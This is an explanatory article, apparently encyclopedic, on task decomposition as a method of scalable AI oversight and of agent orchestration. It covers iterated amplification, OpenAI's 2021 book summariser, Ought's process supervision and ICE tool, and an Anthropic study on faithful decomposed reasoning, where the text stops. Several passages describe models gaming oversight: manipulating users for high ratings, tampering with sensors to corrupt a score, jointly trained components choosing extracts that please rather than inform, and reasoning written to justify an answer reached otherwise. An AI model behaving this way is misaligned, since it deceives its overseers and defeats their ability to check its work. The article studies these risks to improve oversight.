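# Task decomposition in AI: from a method of oversight to a method of agent orchestration

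## What task decomposition is and how it was meant to serve oversight

Task decomposition means splitting a task into smaller tasks and combining their answers into an answer to the whole. Alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, adopted it around 2018 as a way for people to supervise models on work too long or too hard to judge directly. Since about 2024, companies have also used it in products, where one language model splits up a job and passes the parts to others to make the work faster and more thorough. The two uses differ in what people check and in what happens after someone finds a mistake, even though their diagrams can look identical.

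### The oversight problem

To train a machine-learning system, developers need a training signal, which is some measure of how well the system is doing. In Go, a program can count the score. For most useful work, nobody can write such a program, so people provide the signal by showing the model how to do the task or by judging its attempts. Often a person reads two answers and picks the better one, and training makes answers like it more likely.

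All of this depends on the person being able to tell which answer is better. Where they can't, training rewards whatever looks right to them. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) described some tasks as "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. Judging such work by its results can be slow, since comparing two designs for a city's transit system would take about ten years for each data point. A model trained to maximise an easier measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

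Scalable oversight is the search for ways people can judge and train AI systems on such work. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) sets a strict requirement that the method stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed. Better models have made this requirement harder to meet. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that on research tasks without clear criteria, human approval does not show that an answer is correct, and that training on approval concentrates a model's errors where reviewers are least likely to look. People also have little advantage over models to begin with. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave 3,957 safety-related questions to human raters and to Anthropic's Sonnet model. Committees of three raters answered 62.5% correctly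 and the model 65.3%, though the researchers had picked datasets on which both make mistakes.

### Leaves and composition steps

A person who cannot judge a whole task may still be able to split it and judge the pieces. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) assumes that people can identify clear, smaller components of any piece they receive, and that they can do very small instances of the task themselves. In the post's example, a person splits the defence of a network of servers and routers into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks might interact. After many further splits, a person only has to decide whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

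Repeatedly splitting a task produces a tree of smaller tasks. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) applied the idea to whole novels and supplies the usual terms. A leaf task is a piece that nobody splits further, ideally because a person can already do it or evaluate it. A composition step combines the answers to several pieces into the answer to the larger task above them. Small pieces are not always checkable, so a separate term, checkable subquestion, is useful for a piece that makes sense on its own and that a person can judge with the time and knowledge they have. Wu and colleagues call it an open question how far natural tasks can be split this way.

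### Iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues turned task decomposition into a training method. A person answers a hard question with help from several copies of the model being trained, and the model then learns to imitate what the person and the copies produce together. The training consists of four processes that run in parallel.

1. H takes a question, poses a subquestion that would help, and receives X's answer. After a fixed number of such exchanges H writes a final answer. The program stores the whole transcript.
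2. A second model, H′, learns from the transcripts to predict H's decisions: which subquestions H poses, and what H concludes from the subanswers.
3. H′ takes H's place on many more questions, with copies of X again supplying the subanswers. The program stores each question with its final answer.
4. X trains on these pairs of questions and answers.

H′ is meant to reduce the person's work. It only has to learn how to split a task and combine the results, which should take far less data than learning the whole task.

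At first X answers at random, so H can answer only questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers, H uses X's answers to solve slightly harder questions, and X then learns those too. At each stage, H and X together can answer slightly harder questions than X can alone. In one of the paper's test tasks, a permutation σ shuffles 64 items, and the question is where item x ends up after a given number of shuffles, at most 63. H can look up the result of a single shuffle, so two shuffles need two look-ups. Once X can answer directly for two shuffles, four shuffles take two calls to X, because σ⁴(x) = σ²(σ²(x)). Eight and sixteen follow in the same way. Errors also carry over to harder questions, since a composed answer is right only when several subanswers are.

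What counts as a good answer in this loop depends entirely on how H splits the question and weighs the subanswers, because there is no outside score. In the transit example, H must decide which risks are acceptable and how to weigh benefits against costs. Christiano and colleagues hoped that X would learn these value judgements along with the skill.

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy algorithmic problems. X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. Direct training used tens of millions of labelled examples, whereas amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the expert that does the splitting. This is encouraging about the training loop, which might well have been unstable because X learns from answers built on its own earlier ones. But a hand-written program played H, and they concede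 that the experiments do not show whether humans can split interesting real tasks.

The method also discards the tree of subquestions. X is trained only on questions and final answers, so the finished model may reach its conclusions very differently from H. Christiano and colleagues wanted this freedom because considering a problem whole is often much more efficient than solving it in isolated pieces. But it means that nobody can later check one of X's answers part by part. H's influence is in the training data, and overseers have to trust that it carried over to the model.

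### The factored cognition hypothesis

Ought, a non-profit research group, set out to study whether real thinking can be broken into small pieces. The project page for its *Factored Cognition* gives the hypothesis that people can solve difficult problems by combining small, mostly context-free contributions from workers who do not know the big picture. Ought explains this with a thought experiment. A person with fifteen minutes and a computer will probably fail to answer a question from a field of physics they have never heard of. But they might do better if they could delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each of whom also has fifteen minutes of subjective time. If each copy could delegate to 100 more, the person would have 10,100 helpers across two levels. The question is which problems they still could not solve.

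Restricting workers to a small context has two purposes, although people normally think better when they know what a question is for. The first is to make large inputs manageable. Christiano and colleagues consider questions about a hundred-page design document, which H could not take in whole, so they let H look at small parts as needed and hope that the splitting ends in questions about isolated facts. The second is to produce records of thinking from which a model could learn, which Ought wanted. If a worker relies on something they remember from an hour ago, the record of the step lacks part of what produced it, and a model that imitates the record will miss that part too. A narrow context also makes checking easier, because the checker needs to see only what the worker saw. Ought's *Factored Cognition* tutorial accordingly connects the hypothesis with process-based systems, in which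 people supervise the steps of the reasoning, rather than outcome-based ones, in which they supervise only the result.

Christiano and colleagues give some reasons for optimism about amplification. Organisations of people often outperform individuals, and copies of a model have no careers or office politics to manage. Splitting the work need not be efficient either. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, their work already provides a signal for improving the single copy. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary from a 2023 course on AI safety, objects that some tasks are inherently serial, and that in 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a crowd of amateurs coordinated by strong players. Neither objection seems decisive against amplification, because the copies can work one after another and the team only has to outperform its own members. The objections are stronger against the claim that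 enough ordinary people, each working for fifteen minutes, could do anything.

### One tree, used in two ways

Suppose a town council asks whether it can replace all twelve of its diesel buses with electric ones next year with the money it has set aside. Someone splits the question into four subquestions, each of which can be answered in about ten minutes from one document.

- What price and range does the manufacturer's quotation give? £450,000 a bus, and 250 km.
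- What is the longest distance any bus covers in a day, according to the timetable? 190 km.
- How many buses can the depot charge overnight, according to the grid operator's letter? Eight.
- How much does the council's budget set aside? £6 million.

The composition step combines these answers. The council has the £5.4 million that twelve buses cost, and the buses have enough range. But the depot cannot charge four of the twelve, so the answer is no unless the town gets a larger grid connection.

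A person can use the tree for oversight by judging one manageable piece at a time. They might draw the third subquestion at random and check its figure against the grid operator's letter, or draw the composition step and check whether the recommendation follows from the four answers. Wu and colleagues trained their book summariser in roughly this way. They sampled a point in the tree, had a person compare two outputs for it, and trained the model on the comparisons. They kept the rewards local, so a judgement on one piece did not change the reward for any other.

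Some mistakes survive this. Every leaf above may be correct, but none covers whether the manufacturer can deliver by next year. Combining the answers can also introduce errors. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest a new AI model is safe but all rest on one shared assumption. A reader who treats them as independent evidence will be far too confident, even if each paper is sound up to its stated uncertainty. They argue that existing oversight methods have no satisfactory way to combine such answers, and that experts will still disagree about some leaves. They add that splitting still helps as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole.

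The other use of the tree is to orchestrate agents. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as web search, in a loop to pursue a task. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent, or orchestrator, which splits a task, hands out the pieces and combines the results. A subagent works on one piece, usually in its own context window. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are fragments of words.

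An orchestrator reads the council's question, writes the four subquestions and starts four subagents at once. Each reads one document and sends back a line or two. The council gets its answer in little more than the time it takes to read one document, and the full documents stay out of the orchestrator's context window. Anthropic recommends subagents in its documentation for side tasks like these, which would otherwise fill the main conversation with material that nobody will need again.

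The developer then scores only the final answer. Suppose a subagent swaps two digits in the quotation and reports £540,000 a bus. Twelve buses come to £6.48 million, so the orchestrator answers no because of the cost, and that answer still gets full marks. A person who happened to check that leaf would have caught the error in ten minutes.

Splitting up work is an old practice in computing, so the shared structure does not show that product engineers took the method from alignment research. Christiano and colleagues relate their method to dynamic programming, which solves a large problem using stored solutions to smaller ones. Wu and colleagues cite work on task decomposition from 1992 and 1993. Map-reduce, which spreads a large data set over many machines and merges the results, predates today's language models. According to Anthropic, its approach came from engineers who studied how skilled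 people do research and wrote prompts based on their habits, such as splitting up difficult questions.

### Four questions to ask of any split

Since the shape of the tree settles so little, the comparison between systems has to rest on other facts:

- Who chose the split: a person, a fixed rule, or the model?
- Can someone judge a piece on its own?
- Does a person in fact judge it?
- Does that judgement train or correct the system?

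A system can satisfy the second condition and fail the third, even when a person is looking at the screen. In part of their study, Shi and colleagues had Google's Gemini model split each question into subtasks, fill in those it was confident about and leave the rest to human raters. On one dataset the model filled in 96% of the subtasks, so the raters mostly reviewed existing answers. Across all the questions, the raters' accuracy rose slightly, from 62.5% without help to 64.5% with the subtasks. But on the questions that the benchmarked Gemini model got wrong, where human correction is most useful, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not identify the cause, but the results suggest that a person who sees the subtasks may simply accept the model's answers to them.

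In the 2018 experiments, the researchers wrote the task decomposition themselves. A patient person could have checked the answer to each subquestion, such as where an item lands after eight shuffles, but nobody did, so X, the model being trained, learned from unchecked combined answers.

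## OpenAI's book summarizer of 2021

Three years after the toy experiments, OpenAI tried a method closely related to iterated amplification on whole novels. Its model, a version of GPT-3, summarised a book in small sections, then summarised those summaries, and so on until one short summary remained. This time, paid labellers judged individual steps of the work, and OpenAI trained the model on their judgements. *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presented the project as the "first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques".

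Books suit the purpose because nobody can properly judge a summary without reading the book. Wu and colleagues found that a labeller needed over 12 hours on average to read a book and more than another hour to summarise it, whereas a typical piece of the tree took 10 to 15 minutes. They estimated that collecting data without the tree would cost over 50 times as much per data point, and the labelling time for 100,000 pieces would have covered at most 2,000 books. The researchers chose narrative fiction because they expected it to be the hardest kind of text to summarise. A single sentence in a novel tends to describe a small event, so copying out the important sentences does not produce a good summary.

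### How the program built the tree

A program, rather than a person or the model, decided how to split each book. It checked whether a text was short enough to summarise directly and, if not, cut it into chunks of similar length, preferably at chapter ends or blank lines. The chunks had to be small because GPT-3's context window held only 2,048 tokens. An average book had about 120,000 tokens, which made about 200 leaves (the chunks summarised directly) of around 600 tokens each.

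| Level of the tree | What the model reads | Longest summary allowed | Number in an average book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens | About 200 |
| First composition step | 10 to 13 leaf summaries | 192 tokens | About 20 |
| Higher composition steps | Up to 8 summaries from the level below | 384 tokens | A few, ending in one |

Each step was meant to shorten its text by a factor of five to ten. According to Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, the model reduced the 25,433 words of *Romeo and Juliet* to 72 summaries totaling 5,809 words, then to 7 summaries totaling 692 words, and then to a final summary of 116 words. After the first step, the model was working from its own summaries rather than Shakespeare's text.

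A chunk from the middle of a novel makes little sense without what came before it, so the program preceded each chunk with as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit. A model summarising pages 5 and 6 was also given the end of the summaries of pages 1 to 4. Wu and colleagues tried supplying the earlier text itself, which contains more information, but the results got worse because so little of it fitted into the context window.

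Every task in the tree had the same form, so one model could do them all, and no model had to learn how to split tasks. This made the project simpler than iterated amplification. Wu and colleagues also skipped amplification's last stage, training a model to answer without the tree. That would have needed a model with a very large context window, and it would have saved little computation because most of the computation happens at the leaves. The finished system therefore still used the tree, and someone who doubted a fact in a final summary could trace it down through the levels to the passage it came from.

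### What the labellers did

To collect a training example, the program ran the tree with the best models available, picked one node (a single summarising task), and showed a labeller the input the model would receive there. Training used two kinds of data.

The first kind was demonstrations. The labeller wrote a good summary, and GPT-3 learned to imitate it, a method known as behavioural cloning. The second was comparisons, in which the current model wrote two summaries and the labeller chose the better one. A separate reward model learned to predict these choices by giving each summary a score. The gap between two scores stands for the log odds that a labeller prefers the first:

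P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two summaries with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a summary with a one-point lead has about a 73% chance of being preferred. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the summariser to produce higher-scoring summaries, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

Once the model was reasonably good, comparisons were a better use of labellers' time than demonstrations. Labellers made comparisons about three times as fast as they wrote demonstrations. In a test on leaf tasks with a smaller model, training on 5,000 demonstrations plus 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as training on 10,000 demonstrations. Training on 10,000 of each produced a clearly better model than training on 20,000 demonstrations.

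The instructions called for accurate, coherent summaries that covered what mattered. Higher in the tree, summaries were also to convey larger arcs and themes rather than list events. Labellers judged each summary relative to its length, as if that length had been its word budget, so the model could not get a better rating just by writing more.

This feedback stayed local because each node was its own episode, the stretch of activity over which a reinforcement-learning system collects reward, and no reward passed between nodes. If a leaf summary left out a clue that the ending depended on, its reward did not fall when the final summary came out wrong. The benefit was that every reward was for a piece of work that a person could judge in minutes.

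The other rule was that labellers judged a summary only against the text the model had been given, which was part of the book at a leaf and a set of model-written summaries, which might be wrong, at a composition step. Wu and colleagues describe a more demanding version, in which the labeller judges a summary against the part of the book it covers, using the lower summaries as an aid and consulting the original where they conflict. The reward at the top of the tree would then have measured the quality of the book summary itself. The researchers found this version appealing but put it off because their models had short context windows, the software would have become more complicated, and the labellers' task would have been harder.

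People judged the pieces of the task, and their judgements trained the model, but above the lowest level they checked whether a summary was faithful to other summaries.

### Ratings from people who had read the books

For the final test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books. GPT-3's training data predated the books, so the model could not have memorised them. Two labellers read each book and each wrote a summary. They then rated the models' summaries, and each other's, on a scale from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better.

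The best model had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Over 5% of its summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes received the same scores, but on average the model's summaries scored well below the human ones. At this size, models trained by reinforcement learning on comparisons clearly beat those that had only imitated demonstrations. The gap was smaller for models with 6 billion parameters.

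The model's summaries of nonfiction also tended to receive higher ratings. Only six of the 40 books were nonfiction, and their summaries ranked first, second, fourth, fifth, seventh and eleventh by average rating. Wu and colleagues do not regard this as strong evidence, but it fits a method that treats sections separately, since a chapter of history is usually easier to understand on its own than a chapter of a thriller.

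They also ran the system on existing benchmarks, but the results are harder to interpret. On BookSum, a collection of books with reference summaries, it beat earlier systems by three to four points on a measure of word overlap, but some of the books may have been in GPT-3's training data. On NarrativeQA, which poses questions about books and film scripts, a separate question-answering model did fairly well when it read the summaries in place of the books. OpenAI corrected its first claim about this result after learning of earlier work that did better. The largest GPT-3 model, given no summary, beat the published results on all but one of the measures. It had evidently learned much about the books in training, so a good score on NarrativeQA does not show that the summaries preserved the story. The ratings from people who had just read new books are much better evidence of the summaries' quality.

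A smaller experiment on the same benchmark bears on the factored cognition hypothesis, which holds that workers can do their parts without seeing the whole task. Wu and colleagues added the question to every step of the tree, so that each leaf looked for relevant material. In a sample of 100 questions, they judged that 29 could be answered correctly from the final output, compared with 10 from ordinary summaries. The sample was small and the researchers did the marking themselves, but the direction of the result is unsurprising, because a summariser that isn't given the question may drop an obscure fact that answers it. The drawback is that the whole tree has to run again for every question.

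### How errors got through

Whole-book summaries scored lower than the outputs of any individual task that produced them. Wu and colleagues attribute this to mistakes accumulating as summaries were themselves summarized. One of their examples shows how a mistake could pass every check.

In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes it clear that the request is for a dance. The leaf task contained only the passage, and the model wrote that the character was asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeller working from the same passage might well have accepted this. At the next level up, the labeller would have seen only the summary, which included a marriage proposal. A good summary would keep a proposal, so a careful labeller there would favour the output that preserved the mistake.

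Something similar happened with *Romeo and Juliet*. In the final summary, Romeo buys poison to kill Juliet at her grave, when in the play he means it for himself. The error seems to come from a line in which he tells the poison that he must use it at Juliet's grave, and it takes up about a tenth of the final text. Compression makes this kind of error worse, because a sentence that is one of several hundred in the leaf summaries may be one of six or seven in the final summary.

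Other mistakes arose when the model joined summaries together. *In an Instant*, a novel by Suzanne Redfearn, follows a dead girl called Finn who watches over her family and friends after a crash. In one of the model's summaries, her friend Mo dies in the crash but notices her mother at a wedding two paragraphs later. Perhaps the model could not tell who was narrating in chunks that did not name her. The first fault labellers listed was confusion between characters. They also found that summaries gave too much space to early chapters, handled flashbacks badly, and often read like a list of events. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he had been president.

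Some errors came from outside the text. A summary of a *Hunger Games* prequel included characters from the original trilogy who do not appear in the prequel. When the researchers renamed many of the characters in a *Harry Potter* book, the model still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort. Such errors weaken the case for tracing facts through the tree, because a checker who follows one of these statements down to its leaf will find nothing there to support it. The missing support exposes the mistake only if someone checks the statement.

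Wu and colleagues tried collecting more feedback at the upper levels, which might have corrected some of this. They had first trained only on the leaves at the start of each book, then added the composition step directly above them, and they called this group the first subtree. A model trained on this small part of the tree could already summarise whole books. They then trained on nodes from every level. The full-tree models did no better than the first-subtree model, and the last one, trained on the most data, was noticeably worse than the one before it.

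They offer several possible reasons:

- The summaries that fed the upper levels were poor, and labellers agreed with each other less when their input was less coherent. The training signal was therefore noisiest where the summaries mattered most.
- Each round of training changed the model, and with it the summaries that the upper levels received. The model was always working on inputs a little different from those it had learned on.
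- During full-tree training only about a third of the tasks were leaves, although leaves make up roughly nine-tenths of the tree in use. The best full-tree model had become worse at the lower levels in exchange for gains higher up.
- They had barely tuned the largest models because of the expense, and they could not rule out a bug or bad luck.

None of these fully explains the drop, as they admit, because the last model was worse at every level. It is unclear from the experiment whether human feedback on composition steps is of little use or whether this team could not get it to work. That uncertainty is awkward for oversight, because a composition step is where a person is supposed to judge something too large to read.

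### Alignment work or capabilities work

Some readers understandably took the project for ordinary capabilities research, which aims to make models able to do more. A model with room for only a few pages had learned to summarise novels, an ability any company might want. OpenAI's stated motive was different, and the team included Paul Christiano, who had proposed iterated amplification, though the motive alone does not show what the work achieved.

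The argument for calling the summarizer alignment research is that it limits the human work needed for supervision. If people have to read a whole book to produce one training example, longer books take more work to supervise, and long enough tasks become impossible to supervise. With the tree, a longer book means more nodes of the same size. The amount of human data need not grow with the length of the book, or at worst it grows with the logarithm, since each extra level lets the tree cover a text five to ten times longer. The first-subtree result is good evidence for this, because labellers had given feedback only on the opening of each book and one composition step, and the model summarized the rest without more feedback.

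The same result also means that people had supervised very little of what the model did at the top of the task tree. The model needed little human data because it generalised, and only the readers in the final test, who had spent 12 hours on each book, could tell whether it generalised well.

The method's weakness is the quality of its summaries. Fine-tuning a model on whole books, if it could read them, should give better summaries than this tree, because nothing would be lost between the levels. Developers will be tempted to drop a method of oversight that makes the product worse. Defenders of the approach could reply that the tree was only a baseline, and that a better split would recover much of the loss. For example, a character who was too minor for the summary of chapter 1 might reappear in chapter 2. A more flexible system could query a model that had read chapter 1 to find out who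 this person is, which the fixed split doesn't allow.

Wu and colleagues accept that a learned way of splitting the text might help but doubt that it would solve everything. In a mystery, a detail may matter only because of what happens 200 pages later. Resentment between two characters may build through small remarks, each too minor for a chapter summary, even though together they are what the book is about. Asking questions helps when someone knows what to ask, but in these cases the reader often finds that out only at the end.

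These problems matter beyond book summaries. When people can't oversee a task directly and don't know how to split it well, developers fall back on measures that are easy to game. For example, they might judge a plan by whether carrying it out earned a high reward, though they would rather judge beforehand whether the plan was good.

The experiment also could not test whether the tree would help people supervise a model that understood the book better than they did, a limit that was hard to avoid in 2021. GPT-3 was a worse summariser than the labellers supervising it, who could have found every mistake themselves if they had had 12 hours to spare. A harder test would have used the longest texts a model could handle in one go and split them only to help people supervise the model.

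### When the book fits in the window

Others soon saw that the procedure could work without human supervision. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *OpenAI's Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, a user noted that a spokesperson had told VentureBeat that OpenAI had no plans to release the model. The user thought it would be easy to build anyway, by breaking the text into sections, summarising each one, and then summarising the summaries. They already had a simpler program running, which picked out sentences totalling up to 1,500 tokens and had GPT-3 summarise them. Neither the proposed method nor the program used labellers' judgements, which were the point of the original project.

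By 2023 this was a standard way of handling long texts. *BooookScore* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2023) describes summarising books over 100,000 tokens by cutting them into chunks and prompting a language model to merge, update and compress the chunk summaries. The books still had to be cut up because they were too long for the model's context window.

Newer models can read an entire novel at once, which removes that need and the cause of some of the errors above. A model given the whole text has the context to recognize that the request in *Pride and Prejudice* is for a dance, and it can connect a clue in chapter 2 with a murder in chapter 30. It may still fail to use text in its window, so the gain from a single pass also depends on the model. But the fixed tree was there largely to get around a limit of 2,048 tokens, and without that limit, a developer who only wants a summary has little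 reason to accept the losses that come with the tree.

A labeller still needs over 12 hours to read the book, and a summary written in one pass comes with no intermediate summaries to check it against. OpenAI's original argument for the tree, that it lets people evaluate a summary without reading the source, therefore applies as much as before. One model could read the whole book and write the summary, while another builds a tree of section summaries solely to help the labeller judge it. If the summary and the tree disagree about a marriage proposal, the labeller can read the 600-token passage in two or three minutes, and then as much of the chapter as it takes to find the dance.

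## Ought's question-answering programs and Anthropic's test of split reasoning

OpenAI could fix the shape of its tree in advance because every step in summarising a book is the same kind of task. Answering a research question takes many kinds of steps, such as finding papers, judging their methods and weighing their results. Between 2021 and 2023, Ought, the non-profit behind the factored cognition hypothesis, wrote programs that used language models for these steps.

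Ought first tested task decomposition with people. Its co-founder Andreas Stuhlmüller described small experiments, revised almost weekly, with volunteers who already knew the research. Once language models could do the small steps, Ought used them instead of volunteers and built Elicit, an assistant for reviewing academic papers. Stuhlmüller called Elicit "our bet on the compositional approach". It was meant to test whether a program made of understandable subtasks could perform as well as a model trained end to end.

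### Supervising the process

In *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought argue for process-based supervision, in which developers judge each step by whether it is the right thing to do at that point, instead of adjusting every part of the system to raise one score for the final result. Engineers had to work this way on the James Webb Space Telescope, since they could not launch a few hundred telescopes and keep the best design. They trusted the telescope because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them.

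Another of their example questions is whether iron supplements would help a particular person. A careful reader first settles which supplement and which benefit they care about, then lists candidate papers. They check whether each paper studied similar people, was a randomised trial, and has an acceptable risk of bias. They use only the papers that pass in the final answer. Someone can demonstrate each step to a model, and check the model's attempt, without ever learning whether the supplements worked.

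This matters because many outcomes, such as the effects of a vaccine over several decades, come too late to learn from. Data are plentiful for tasks with quick results, such as keeping people watching videos. If developers can train only on outcomes, AI will improve faster at holding people's attention than at helping them plan.

Stuhlmüller and Byun also argue that training without outcome scores is safer because it gives the system no score to game. These scores can only approximate what people want, and a capable system may find it easier to corrupt the measurement, for instance by tampering with sensors, than to do the job well.

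The safety argument is slightly overstated. A person's approval of a step is also a measure, and a model trained on it can learn to write steps that only look right. Smaller steps should reduce the difference between looking right and being right, but not eliminate it. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, because training sets their internal weights to whatever makes the whole network work. People can supervise what passes between model calls, but the computation inside each call remains opaque.

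### The pull of the final score

Stuhlmüller and Byun thought that outcome-based systems might prevail anyway. Developers begin with a system in which every part has a clear job, and they track an overall score of how well it works. They can almost always raise that score by training all the parts together on it. But this training changes what the parts do, and soon nobody can interpret any of them in isolation.

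Suppose one model writes search queries, a second picks out relevant extracts, and a third writes an answer from them. The developer trains all three on users' ratings of the answer. The second model may then learn to pick extracts that lead the third to write a pleasing answer, whether or not they are the most relevant ones. This would raise the system's score but make its tree of steps less useful to anyone checking it, because the model at the step labelled "relevant extracts" would no longer be choosing them for relevance.

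Stuhlmüller and Byun cite MuZero, a system that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level. One of its three networks looks like a model of how the game works, but because all three are trained together to maximise reward, that network need not represent the game in a way a person could interpret.

They call outcome-based optimisation an attractor, a state that systems tend to move towards and then stay in. Researchers in computer vision and language processing had started with structured systems and replaced them with end-to-end systems that did much better. DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for reinforcement learning on outcomes than for collecting feedback on steps, and their researchers tended to prefer outcome-based methods even when these worked less well.

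A process-based system might resist the pull if one of its parts reviewed every proposed change and rejected any that blurred the other parts' roles. Stuhlmüller and Byun admitted that this would protect only individual systems, and only if parts with a clear role can be distinguished fairly sharply from parts without one. But their case did not depend on process supervision being adopted everywhere. They expected people to switch to it for the highest-stakes uses if early advanced systems caused trouble, provided someone had already worked out how to build process-based systems.

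In 2022 they thought either process-based or outcome-based systems could prevail, with process-based systems ahead because most software used machine learning only for small, interpretable steps. The next year, in *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) wrote more bluntly that, without scalable infrastructure, they expected outcome-based training to "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise". Another disadvantage of process supervision was labelling. In a comparison they cite, Uesato and colleagues found that on maths word problems, feedback on the process improved the reasoning steps but needed more labelling than feedback on outcomes.

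### Finding the step that failed

Reppert and colleagues, who all worked at Ought, set out to build some of the missing infrastructure. In their workflow, called iterated decomposition, a developer writes a program that splits a task into a few model calls, then runs it on examples with known answers. The developer finds the calls responsible for wrong answers and improves them, perhaps by splitting them further, supplying more context or rewriting the prompt. The developer repeats this cycle until the program works well or the budget runs out.

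When one run makes hundreds or thousands of calls, the faulty one is difficult to find. Ought therefore built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), which records and displays a trace, meaning the inputs, outputs and intermediate values of each function in a run. A developer can view the calls as a tree, open any of them to read the exact prompt, and compare all calls to the same function in a table.

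The researchers tested the workflow on the kinds of questions Elicit's users ask about papers. Their baseline was the method Elicit used at the time, in which a ranking model picked the paragraph most relevant to the question and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 answered from that paragraph alone. All results come from test examples that the researchers had held back while improving the programs.

| Question about the paper | Answers tested | Baseline | Final program |
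|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups of participants did each trial compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did each group adhere to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions from Qasper, a set about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

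On the placebo question, the baseline got 14 trials wrong, all of which had used a placebo. Each time, the ranking model had missed the passage that stated this most clearly. The developers added two methods based on how they read such papers themselves. One identified the groups in the trial, described each, and asked whether any looked like a placebo group. The other asked what each paragraph indicated about a placebo and combined the answers.

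Accuracy rose to 98%, but the traces in ICE showed that the paragraph route was almost entirely responsible. Another route contributed almost nothing because, whenever the program found a likely placebo group, it also found that participants might have been able to tell which group they were in, so it reported the result as unclear. A developer who saw only the final score could easily have credited the more elaborate reasoning.

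The adherence task shows how inspecting the steps directed the repairs. Four-fifths of the baseline's errors were claims that the paper did not mention adherence when it did, and every one of these came from the ranking step. Given the correct passages, the same answering step reached 77%, so the developers worked on selection first. For each paragraph, they had text-davinci-002 calculate how probable it found a fixed sentence saying that the excerpt did not contain the answer:

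score = exp[(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)]

Here x₁ to xₜ are the tokens of that sentence, and the score is the geometric mean of their probabilities. A low score means the sentence is unlikely under the model, so the paragraph probably does contain the answer. The program selected 76% of the relevant paragraphs, up from 9%, and accuracy rose from 53% to 61%.

The traces also exposed mistakes in the answering step. For example, when a paper said compliance was good and then gave figures, the model would leave out the figures. The researchers added an expert's sample answers to the prompt to show the model how much detail to include, and accuracy reached 70%. They reused this method on Qasper, with sample answers from that dataset. The gain there is the best evidence that they had not just fitted the program to clinical trials.

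Some of the other gains are less secure. The improvement in placebo descriptions, from 5 correct to 13, rests on only 20 answers. The 135 adherence answers are not independent, since several can come from one paper. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" classified 94% of trials correctly, almost matching the full program, though it described only 10% of the placebos correctly. Adherence accuracy fell from 61% to 54% when the program took the extra step of rereading the selected paragraphs and discarding those it classified as unnecessary.

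Even so, Ought's programs became more accurate as they became easier to check, because smaller steps made mistakes easier to find and correct. According to Reppert and colleagues, splitting the task helped mostly by letting the model make better use of long papers. Given the paper directly in its prompt, the model described only 30% of the placebos correctly. Much of the advantage therefore depended on the difficulty that models of the time had with long texts, as it had with the book summariser.

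The supervision was also easier than the kind needed for tasks beyond human ability, because the developer who did the checking always had the correct answer. The developer also used final accuracy to guide the work, which makes iterated decomposition partly outcome-based by Stuhlmüller and Byun's own definition. The parts mostly kept their meaning because the person revising them wanted to understand them. Reppert and colleagues expected models eventually to write the splits, diagnose the errors and revise the programs, but hoped that people would still be able to understand the process in principle.

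### Whether the model uses its stated steps

A readable step is useful for oversight only if it helped produce the answer. Models often write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. But a model can reach an answer for other reasons and write steps to justify it. Reasoning is called faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

Separate contexts are a possible remedy. Reppert and colleagues point out that if one call writes the reasoning and another must work out the answer from that reasoning alone, the reasoning must be part of what caused the answer. Stuhlmüller gave the same reason for keeping Ought's contexts narrow.

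In 2023, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tested this idea at Anthropic in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They compared three ways of answering questions such as whether the cartoon dog Scooby Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch.

- **Chain of thought:** The model reasons step by step in one context and then answers.
- **Chain-of-thought decomposition:** The model writes subquestions and answers them in turn, still in one context.
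- **Factored decomposition:** The model writes subquestions and answers each in a fresh context, without the original question or the other subquestions. It might ask what kind of animal Scooby Doo is and how big a kangaroo's pouch is. When "Great Dane" comes back, it asks how big a Great Dane is. A final call receives the original question with all the subanswers.

The model was built on the same base model as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. It answered 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four collections, which tested whether it knew school science, avoided common misconceptions and could combine facts. Each method's prompt included worked examples built from the same 14 questions.

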